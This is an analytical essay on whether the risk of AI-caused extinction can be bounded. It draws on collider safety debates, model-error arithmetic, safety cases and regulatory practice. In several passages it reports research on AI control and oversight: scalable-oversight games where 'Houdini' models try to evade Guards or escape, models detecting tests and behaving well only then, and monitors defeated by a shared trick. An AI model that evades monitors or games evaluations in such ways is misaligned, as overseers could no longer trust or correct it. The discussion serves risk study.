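An *upper estimate* is a figure backed by an argument that the true risk doesn't exceed it and a statement of how confident people should be in that argument. An opponent who picks the highest figure from an agreed list tests a verdict against a pessimistic estimate, but her choice doesn't show that the true risk is no higher. In the worked case, where accepting a risk of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 breaks even at 5%, an upper estimate of 4% that was certain to be correct would favour acceptance under every standard decision rule described earlier. Real upper estimates are never certain, so the verdict depends a good deal on how likely they are to be wrong and how high the risk could be if they are.

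### Four kinds of upper figure

The simplest upper bound on the risk is the highest estimate in a survey. Surveying more people can raise this bound but never lower it, and a single answer of 99.99% makes it almost certainly correct but useless. Excluding people who give such answers makes the bound more informative, but it then holds only if at least one remaining person's estimate is correct or too high, which nobody can check for extinction.

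Another candidate is a high percentile of one person's uncertainty, but this can be lower than her mean estimate. The decision-maker in the three-view example puts 60% weight on a risk of 0.5%, 30% on 5% and 10% on 60%. Her 90th percentile is 5%, because she is 90% sure that the right figure is no higher than that. Yet her mean, which she should act on in a now-or-never choice, is 7.8%. A percentile is well founded if the person has a record of being right about as often as she claims. People can build such a record by forecasting events like elections, but they can't build one for extinctions.

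A statistical confidence limit comes from counting failures in repeated trials. It is well founded if the trials are independent and resemble the situation people care about.

Finally, a bound can come from an argument that the risk can't exceed some figure if certain premises are true. This requires no trials of the disaster itself, but the bound is only as reliable as the premises.

Someone who is 95% sure that the risk is at most 1% could still have an overall probability of disaster above the break-even point, because her estimate doesn't limit the risk in the other 5% of cases. If disaster were certain in those cases, her overall probability could be as high as 5.95%.

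### What a clean record can show

If each trial has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. Sixty trials without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 5%, and 300 give about 1%. If the risk were above the limit, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. The probability that the risk is below the limit also depends on what people had reason to believe before the trials, so it need not be 95%.

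We can't run such trials for extinction. Humanity can go extinct only once, with nobody left to record the result, and we can learn little about the years after powerful AI from the years before it. Past survival is also biased evidence. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that observers can only find that their species has survived so far, however dangerous their surroundings are. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes the same point about natural disasters. We can't expect to find traces of a disaster that would have prevented our existence, even though one that large may happen in the future.

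Developers can at least run an AI model millions of times, far more than 300. But copies of one model share the same flaws, so a million runs may amount to very few independent trials. The runs may also not be representative. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of them.

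Near misses and smaller incidents are more useful evidence than survival alone. They can show that an early step towards disaster, such as an AI system getting past its controls, does happen, and roughly how often. They can also expose a bad risk model if it predicts far more or far fewer small accidents than occur.

Records of small incidents can't show how often one would grow into a catastrophe. If AI systems escaped control 100 times without a disaster, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the risk at 3% per escape. At that limit, 20 more escapes would carry a 46% chance of at least one disaster. Later escapes would also probably involve more capable systems, to which the earlier record may not apply. Asteroid impacts are different because a theory connects the small ones to the large ones.

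### Allowing for a faulty argument

Without trials, an upper estimate has to come from an argument, and arguments can be wrong. *Model error* is the chance that the argument or model behind an estimate is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The total is

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it fails × risk if it fails)

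Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, but the risk is 20% if the argument is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. The last column of the table assumes instead that disaster is certain if the argument is wrong.

| Chance that the argument fails | Total if the risk is then 20% | Total if the risk is then 100% |
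|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 25.1% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 30.1% |

The total risk passes the 5% threshold when the chance that the argument fails reaches about 25%, or about 5% under the harsher assumption. The argument's own risk estimate has little effect on the total. If that estimate were one in a billion instead of 0.1%, a 10% chance of failure would still give a total of 2%.

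Ord and colleagues divide the possible faults in a careful argument into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years in the nineteenth century, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Calculation mistakes are common too. One study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. As a rough lower bound on how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do.

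These rates come from mature sciences. Arguments about how future AI systems will behave have no comparable record, and they probably fail at least as often.

Ord and colleagues accept that allowing for model error can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. If an argument puts the chance of extinction at 90%, but has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall estimate falls to about 65%. The correction raises low estimates because there is much more room above them than below.

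A second argument can lower the estimate if it is independent of the first. If each has a 30% chance of failing, both fail only 9% of the time, and the total in the example falls from 6.1% to 1.9%. But if both assume that the AI can't recognise a test, they may fail together, in which case the second adds almost nothing.

The risk if the argument fails is the hardest number to defend. The concerned participants in the 2023 study might well put it at 20%, while the sceptics might put it close to 0.12%, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. The two sides would still disagree, but if the argument has a 10% chance of failing, their estimates of the overall risk would differ by about two percentage points instead of 20.

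### Brookhaven and the killer strangelets

Particle physicists have tried harder than anyone else to bound the chance that an experiment destroys the world. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek was trying to allay that fear but seems to have started another by mentioning *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

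Wilczek was one of four physicists who then reviewed the danger for the laboratory. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that a disaster would require four conditions: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough, the collider can make them, and they carry a negative charge. Theory counted against each of these conditions.

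Cosmic rays, the fast particles that strike everything in space, also provided evidence. Over five billion years, the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned at RHIC.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found the Moon's survival less reassuring. They calculated that it limited the chance of disaster in five years of running only to about 1 in 1,000. The argument also had a loophole, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it stopped, whereas RHIC's head-on beams might leave one almost at rest. They therefore used cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and destroy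 them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see so few explosions that Dar and his colleagues put the chance of disaster at RHIC below about 1 in 500 million a year.

This bound also had a loophole, which Jaffe and colleagues credit to others. A strangelet that decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second would be gone before any star formed, but might still last long enough to do harm on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues thought both this and the assumptions Dar and colleagues had used to discard the Moon as evidence were far-fetched. They wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions," and preferred to rely on theory.

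Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that some of the reassurance relied on our own survival. This matters most for another possible disaster, in which a collision tips empty space into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues had put that risk below 2 in 10³⁶, because some 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had not caused it. But nobody could see such an event coming, so every observer finds that none has reached them, whatever the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the ages of planets and stars to calculate a limit of 1 in a trillion a year for accelerators.

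The repair had faults too. Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that for most kinds of catastrophe, the date when the Earth formed is no evidence of how often planets are destroyed. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes and apply the formation date only to the decay of empty space. They still assume that natural events are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause a disaster. Kent noted that under conservative assumptions the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only 10.

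Capable physicists with excellent data quickly found gaps in one another's bounds on the risk of a strangelet disaster, though these gaps don't make such a disaster likely.

### Kent's criticism of the acceptable level

Even if every bound was correct, somebody had to decide whether it was low enough. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complained that nobody had seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment goes ahead. He multiplied each bound by a world population of six billion to estimate the expected deaths.

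| Evidence | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, fast destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most conservative assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent", but Kent thought no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. The reviewers withdrew that description after Kent's criticism, but as far as he knew, the laboratory never sought new authorisation based on the revised assessment.

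Multiplying the bound by the world's population is ordinary risk analysis, although the leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd". Kent cautions that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk may well have been zero. His test is whether people would still go ahead if they knew that the risk equalled the bound. If they wouldn't, they need other evidence besides the bound.

Kent compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, under which the highest acceptable risk is roughly a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaling that up to everyone alive gives a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or about 1 in 10²² if future generations count. He concedes that these limits leave out the benefits of an experiment. Supporters of AI expect enormous benefits, so the limits would be far too strict as a break-even point for AI. His advice on procedure applies much better.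 He says that people should agree on the acceptable risk well before the experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should take part.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The black-hole question came up again in 2008 with CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), because under some theories with extra dimensions of space it could create microscopic black holes. Wilczek had earlier given theoretical reasons why accelerators of the time couldn't make any, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined those reasons.

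*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reports that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. If those were fair trials, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of 0.003% for one programme. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV* (2008) arrived at 0.0017% for the Earth alone and called it "quite small", though by Kent's method it amounts to about 110,000 expected deaths. The limit becomes far lower if we include the Sun, which has received the equivalent of a billion LHC programmes, or all the visible stars, which have received the equivalent of 10³¹ programmes.

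The difference in speed mattered here as well, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore built their case in layers:

1. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost at once, by several separate lines of reasoning.
2. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, with no visible harm.
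3. If they were somehow both stable and neutral, then in some theories they would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. In the theories where they would grow quickly, they would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Wherever a quantity was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, in which a microscopic black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a dense star.

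Ord and colleagues admired this structure because each layer covers for a failure of the one before, but they thought it insufficient alone. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, a figure nobody had argued for. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published odds of a black-hole disaster, though Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. At that level, practically all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

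### What made those bounds possible

The physicists could learn from an enormous number of natural collisions whose consequences they could observe. A well-tested theory connected those collisions to the ones in the machine, and they knew how many collisions the machine would make and at what energy. People had proposed only a handful of ways the machine might destroy the world, and each depended on conditions that physicists could examine one at a time.

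AI has almost none of these advantages. Nobody has observed superintelligence being built on other planets, and no established theory predicts what goals a trained system will have. Developers know how much computing power they used to train a system, but not everything it can do. The list of ways AI might cause a disaster is open-ended, partly because a capable system could find new ones. Unlike gold nuclei, an AI system may also behave better when someone is testing it.

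Developers can study weaker systems before they build stronger ones, as physicists did with accelerators. But an upper bound on the risk from a weaker system may not hold for a stronger one. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, carried out a new safety analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. AI developers release new models every few months, so they may need to redo such analyses much more often.

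*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends trying to estimate AI risk. It argues that risk managers often have to derive contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. This is a fair reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is an upper bound.

### Causal risk models and safety cases

The most conventional approach borrows from nuclear power and aviation. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely each path is and how much damage it would do. To estimate the probability of a single path, analysts multiply the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

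Touzet and colleagues found that existing work on AI falls well short of this. Published scenarios tend to cover one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain. Most published measurements are of AI models' capabilities, which are inputs to a risk model rather than probabilities of harm.

Experts have to fill the gaps with their own judgement, which brings unsupported numbers into the estimate. Suppose an AI would have to get past a monitor and then a separate access control, and experts think each fails one time in ten. The chance that both fail is 1% if the failures are independent but 10% if the same trick defeats both. Analysts also need to include a figure for paths that nobody thought of, since leaving it out treats their risk as zero, and this is easy to miss. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal methods for questioning experts and testing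 their calibration. These methods should improve the estimates for steps that resemble past events, but they can do much less for the final steps to extinction.

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. One claim might be that the model isn't capable of a certain attack, and another that a monitor would detect an attempt. Critics can then challenge specific claims and the evidence for them. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, written during the Brookhaven dispute, recommends assigning people to play devil's advocate, which would also suit AI.

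Touzet and colleagues stress that safety cases don't aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. Anyone who wants an upper estimate from one must therefore add an estimate of the chance that the case is wrong. Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent claims, and the risk is 0.1% if all of them hold and 20% otherwise. The total risk is about 2% if people are 99% sure of each claim, but it rises to 5.3%, which is above the break-even point, if they are 97% sure of each. I doubt any reviewer could tell those two levels of confidence apart.

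Evidence is also missing for the most ambitious safety cases. *AI control* means safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to defeat them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers have published a structure for arguing that such safeguards are sufficient, but nobody has yet demonstrated such a safety case. The paper also found no record of any leading AI company using, in production, the protocols that researchers have proposed for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

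### Bengio's bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard that would calculate a ceiling on the risk of each action before an AI takes it, and block the action if the ceiling is too high. The proposal assumes that one of a set of theories about the world is correct. If nobody knows which, the highest risk that any of them predicts is a safe ceiling. Because some theories fit the evidence better than others, the method multiplies each theory's probability by the risk of harm it predicts. It then picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted risk as the ceiling.

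In the three-view example, the products are 0.3%, 1.5% and 6%, so the method picks the most dangerous view and sets the ceiling at 60%. Suppose safety tests then give results that are three times as likely on the two safer views as on the most dangerous one. The ceiling stays at 60% after one such result and drops to 5% after a second.

Bengio and colleagues prove that when observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, the true risk eventually stays at or below this ceiling. The proof requires the correct theory to be among those considered and to start with a probability above zero. The result doesn't establish how much evidence is enough, so nobody could say whether two tests would be enough in the example. When the observations aren't independent, the bound holds only with a chosen probability, and choosing a higher probability generally makes the bound looser.

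Unsupported numbers enter through the starting probabilities, which experts disagree about in the case of AI. The method also needs data about which outcomes are harmful, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing that data to future work. Even a low upper limit on the risk from each action wouldn't be enough for a decision about the century, because the risks accumulate. An AI that took a million independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million risk of harm, would have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

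### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the *Compton constant* as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. Max Tegmark, a co-author, wants AI companies to calculate it before they build such a system.

The experiments pitted language models against each other in four games. One side, called Houdini, tried to evade oversight, and the other, called the Guard, tried to prevent it. The team rated each model's skill in both roles, as chess players are rated, and measured how skill rose with general ability. They then calculated how well a weaker system could oversee a stronger one if oversight happened in stages, with each system that passed inspection becoming the Guard for the next. The table shows the results for a gap of 400 rating points. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can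 expect to score about 9% of the available points.

| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The failure rates, from 48% to 91%, are alarming if they are any guide to real oversight. Even the lowest is poor, since a judge who guessed would be wrong in only half the debates. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark had put the chance of a highly advanced AI threatening humanity at 90%.

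But no measurements show that results from the games carry over to reality. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, which may not resemble deception that arises in training. Many of the planted backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and the calculation treats each stage of oversight as independent. These simplifications could make the failure rates too high or too low, so the results can't be used as an upper or lower estimate. Engels and colleagues call the games relatively simple and look to more realistic tests for a usable figure.

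The name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who is supposed to have approved the first atomic bomb test in 1945 after learning that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was low enough. Kent traces the story to an interview in which the limit was three in a million. Engels and colleagues give it as 3 in 100,000, and News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a newspaper report, has one in three million. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest. Kent found no such probability in the physicists' analysis. They gave strong physical reasons why the atmosphere wouldn't burn, but admitted that their argument was complicated and needed more work. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

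A real Compton constant would also have to cover more than one generation of AI. Engels and colleagues point out that the risks accumulate if each new generation brings a fresh chance of permanently losing control. At 5% per generation and one generation a year, the chance of still being in control falls to half in about 13.5 years. Keeping the total risk below 5% until 2100 would require a risk of no more than about 0.07% per generation. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that through testing alone would take about 4,300 independent and representative trials without a failure for each new generation.

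## Whether acceptance should require a bounded upper estimate

One possible rule is to accept a risk of AI catastrophe only if a well-founded upper estimate of it, and not just a best guess, is below the break-even probability. Upper estimates of AI risk are so hard to produce that this rule could delay development for years.

A well-founded estimate specifies the disaster and the date, rests on an argument that outsiders can examine, and allows for the chance that the argument is wrong. In the worked case, the break-even probability for AI-caused human extinction by 2100 is 5%. Suppose a developer can show that the risk is at most 1% if her safety argument is sound, that the argument has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the risk is at most 20% if it is wrong. Her upper estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, so she may go ahead. If the risk could instead be as high as 60%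 when the argument is wrong, her upper estimate is 6.9% and she may not go ahead, however low her best guess is.

The requirement permits any risk that the decision-maker can show to be below 5%, and her argument passed even with a 10% chance of being wrong. But the requirement is stricter than expected value. In the earlier case where the most dangerous view had a weight of only 3%, the mean risk was 2.6% and expected value favoured accepting. Under the requirement, she must also justify the 3% weight. If she can't rule out that the 60% view deserves a weight of 10%, her upper estimate is about 6.7% and she has to decline or wait. The requirement resembles the worst-case rule, except that somebody has to argue for the top of the range instead of just collecting estimates.

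Two advocates of caution come close to this position, though neither ties the demand for evidence to a break-even probability. Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before deployment. Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

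### Why a best guess might not be enough

A carmaker can recall a faulty car, and a court can make the carmaker compensate victims, but neither remedy works after extinction. The break-even formula already includes the size of that loss, so irreversibility is not a reason to count it again. Irreversibility does add option value to waiting, because people who wait can still choose to proceed later. Requiring a bounded upper estimate of the risk gives them a way to tell when they have waited long enough.

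The lack of compensation affects what developers do before a disaster. A chemical company that might have to pay for an explosion has a financial reason to find out how likely one is. An AI company can't lose more than it owns, which is tiny compared with what everybody else would lose, so it has too little financial reason to investigate the risk.

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and his family. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example mostly shows that five minutes is worth very little, and AI could bring far larger benefits. Häggström admits this but points out two other differences that make the AI case worse. The taxi driver asks permission, and the passenger knows the odds. If the driver said the risk was probably one in a million, the passenger would want to know how he arrived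 at that estimate.

Bengio complains that many arguments for not worrying are the intuitions of people who feel certain but offer no convincing chain of reasoning. A low guess from such a person may reflect only a failure to imagine how things could go wrong. People can also fail to see that a technology is safe, and a carefully calculated mean already allows for both possibilities. But people often give the most likely value or the median as their best guess, and either can be far below the mean, as in the three-view example. Requiring a bounded upper estimate is therefore most useful against careless guesses, and adds much less when someone has worked out a mean and published the weights.

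The best argument for requiring a bounded upper estimate is that it gives developers a reason to produce evidence. Suppose a developer wants to launch and is allowed to do so on a best guess of a 2.6% risk of catastrophe. A safety test can't help her, because she can already launch and a bad result would stop her. If she needs a bounded upper estimate, she can't launch without the test, so she has a reason to pay for it. She also has a reason to choose the tests most likely to reassure people, so someone else should choose them.

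OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 based on something like a best guess. According to Häggström, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that more research was needed to understand these risks. The guess seems to have been right, but that could be because the risk was low or because people were lucky, so it doesn't show that the evidence was good enough.

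### Accepting the same risk many times

Accepting an independent 3% risk of catastrophe ten times gives about a 26% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The online essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* uses this accumulation to support an absolute rule that people must refuse extinction risks now. It argues that anyone who accepts one such risk for a good enough reason will accept the next one too, and that extinction becomes practically certain if humanity keeps promising to stop later.

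The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term *Faust parameter* for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI, and he put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up over GPT-5, GPT-6 and every release by other companies. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

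The arithmetic is right if the risks are independent, but they may not be. Suppose the 3% is a credence that the current way of building AI always ends in disaster, and that otherwise it never does. Ten releases then carry a total risk of 3%, because if the first is safe, the other nine are too. Real releases probably fall between this case and full independence, so ten of them would carry a total risk between 3% and 26%.

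A reader of the essay objected that success with AI might make the world safe enough that nobody has to draw from the urn again. The essay allows exceptions if AI lowers the overall risk of extinction or if the alternative is a fate worse than extinction, such as permanent worldwide tyranny.

Whether repeated acceptance is a mistake also depends on how much total benefit the gambles bring. In the worked case, the future is worth 19 units without AI and 20 with it. If each of ten gambles adds a full unit, humanity has a 74% chance of a future worth 29. The expected value is 21.4, which is better than the 19 units without AI. Anyone who assigns these values is therefore committed to accepting a 26% risk of extinction over the ten gambles, and anyone who finds that risk intolerable has a reason to reconsider the values. If all ten gambles together add only one unit, the expected value falls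 to 14.7 and accepting them is a mistake. Successive releases of AI models look more like the second case, because each supplies only part of what people hope for from transformative AI.

People can keep accepting some risk without making extinction nearly certain, as long as they limit the total. If they accepted a risk of 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and kept halving it, the total would never reach 2%. Somebody who expects ten independent decisions and wants to keep the total below 5% can allow about 0.5% for each. Estimates of extinction by 2100 already cover every release before then, so they aren't comparable to the limit for a single release.

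### Testing the objections

One objection to requiring a bounded upper estimate is that no transformative technology could have met the requirement. Nobody in 1780 could have put an upper limit on the harm from steam engines. Supporters can reply that the requirement wouldn't have applied, because nobody then had a credible argument that steam would end humanity. This reply is good but incomplete, because steam power indirectly led to climate change and to industries that could build nuclear weapons. A rule limited to dangers people could already describe would have missed both, and widening it to every possible danger would have kept humanity poor. AI is unusual because some of the people building it have described the danger in advance and put numbers on it. The objection therefore works against a general rule for new technology, but not against a rule for systems whose makers think they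 might kill everyone.

The requirement can still amount to a ban if the payoffs make the break-even probability tiny. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Counting the 10¹⁶ future people in one of Bostrom's more conservative estimates raises that to 10 billion. Häggström isn't willing to forbid such a risk on this calculation alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh very small probabilities of very large losses. Bengio rejects the comparison some people make between worrying about AI and Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite loss should decide what we do, because 5%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, is not a tiny probability. With a break-even probability of a few percent, he is right, and the requirement doesn't depend on multiplying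 tiny probabilities by huge losses.

Critics also point out that an upper estimate rests on judgement as much as a best guess does, but the judgements are easier to challenge when a developer has to write them down separately. An engineer can test the claim that a monitor catches 99% of escape attempts, but not a single estimate of 3% risk for the century. Still, many of the judgements in an upper estimate for superintelligence can't be tested today. For example, no test could establish that the risk is at most 20% if the argument fails. Supporters should admit that, for now, their requirement amounts to a pause on building superintelligence.

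Declining has risks of its own, and nobody has an upper estimate for those either. Aaronson tolerated 2% because so much else threatens humanity that he thought the hope of AI saving us was worth the gamble. The reader who made the point about the urn answered that the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI seems vanishingly small for several decades, so humanity has time to coordinate a pause. That judgement also lacks an upper bound. If the reader is right, the main downsides of a limited delay are ordinary deaths, which actuaries can count, and the risk from less careful rivals.

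Bengio underrates the benefits people would give up. He writes that quickly doubling life expectancy isn't worth much if it comes with a risk of everybody dying, but that depends on the size of the risk. In Jones's model, faster growth and a doubled life expectancy together justify a 29% risk of extinction.

The remaining objection is that whoever sets the standard of proof decides the outcome. The table gives the upper limit on the risk per trial after a run of independent, representative trials with no failures.

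| Trials without a failure | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% |

With a break-even probability of 5%, 100 clean trials are enough at 99% confidence but not at 99.9%, so a regulator can choose the level that suits their view of AI. This is a serious problem, but a rule that lets people act on a best guess also has a standard of proof, and the developer usually judges whether she has met it. The remedy, as with payoffs, is to set the level before anybody sees the results.

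Setting the requirement early can impose pointless work. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were clear in outline, but nobody knew what form they would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then could easily have had this effect. That is a reason to set the required level of confidence by law but leave the choice of tests to people who can revise it.

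### Precaution that doesn't defeat itself

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precautionary principles, which tell people to avoid an activity unless somebody has shown it to be safe, are paralysing. Regulating an activity creates risks, as does leaving it alone, so such a principle forbids both. People miss this when they concentrate on only one of the dangers. Sunstein does support a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions.

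In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel defends a version of the principle meant to survive this criticism. He requires precautions to be proportionate, which means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is *consistent* if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also forbid it, and *efficient* if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

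Steel's consistency test applies to the requirement. Suppose the limit is 5% and a careful developer's upper estimate for launching now is 8%, so she must pause to meet the requirement. After a year, her own system would carry a risk of at most 1.6%. But there is up to a 60% chance that a rival would launch first with a system that carries a 10% risk. The upper estimate for pausing is therefore 0.4 × 1.6% + 0.6 × 10%, or about 6.6%. This is also above the limit, so she can't use the requirement to justify pausing on her own. If inspectors could hold the chance of a rival launch to 15%, the upper estimate would fall to about 2.9%, and pausing would meet the requirement. Efficiency would then favour a one-year pause over a permanent ban that achieved no more.

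Standard decision theory leads only to a comparison of expected values, which sometimes favours taking the risk. It does not lead to the precautionary principle, although Bengio says scientific decision theory does. Sunstein's and Steel's narrower principles are easier to defend because both require people to examine the precaution as closely as the danger.

### How nuclear and aviation regulators handle uncertainty

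In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy statement that set two safety goals for nuclear power plants. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. Because these goals are hard to check directly, the commission's staff use simpler ones. The main one is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

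In its policy statement, the commission tells analysts to compare *mean* estimates with the goals, not a 95th percentile, so it doesn't strictly require an upper estimate. But it expects analysts to work out the uncertainty first, and a small chance of a very high risk raises the mean. The commission also doesn't rely on the calculation alone. It requires several layers of protection, so that one mistake in the analysis shouldn't lead to a disaster. When an owner wants to change a plant's design or operation, the commission's guidance calls for closer review the nearer the calculated risk comes to the limit.

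Similarly, under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, a system failure that would destroy a large airliner must be extremely improbable, which means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure comes from past accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with faulty systems causing roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the resulting rate of one in ten million equally among them. They deal with uncertainty partly by also requiring that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer says that failure is.

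Opponents of the requirement are right that it goes beyond what these regulators ask. But the regulators can accept an average because they have decades of operating records and designs whose failures they largely understand. AI developers have neither, which leaves them little from which to calculate a mean and makes the case for some allowance above it stronger for AI than for a reactor.

### What AI developers and governments require in late 2026

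Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of their most capable models, and that most such efforts are voluntary. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company won't deploy a model with high-risk capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, and a committee of its board oversees them.

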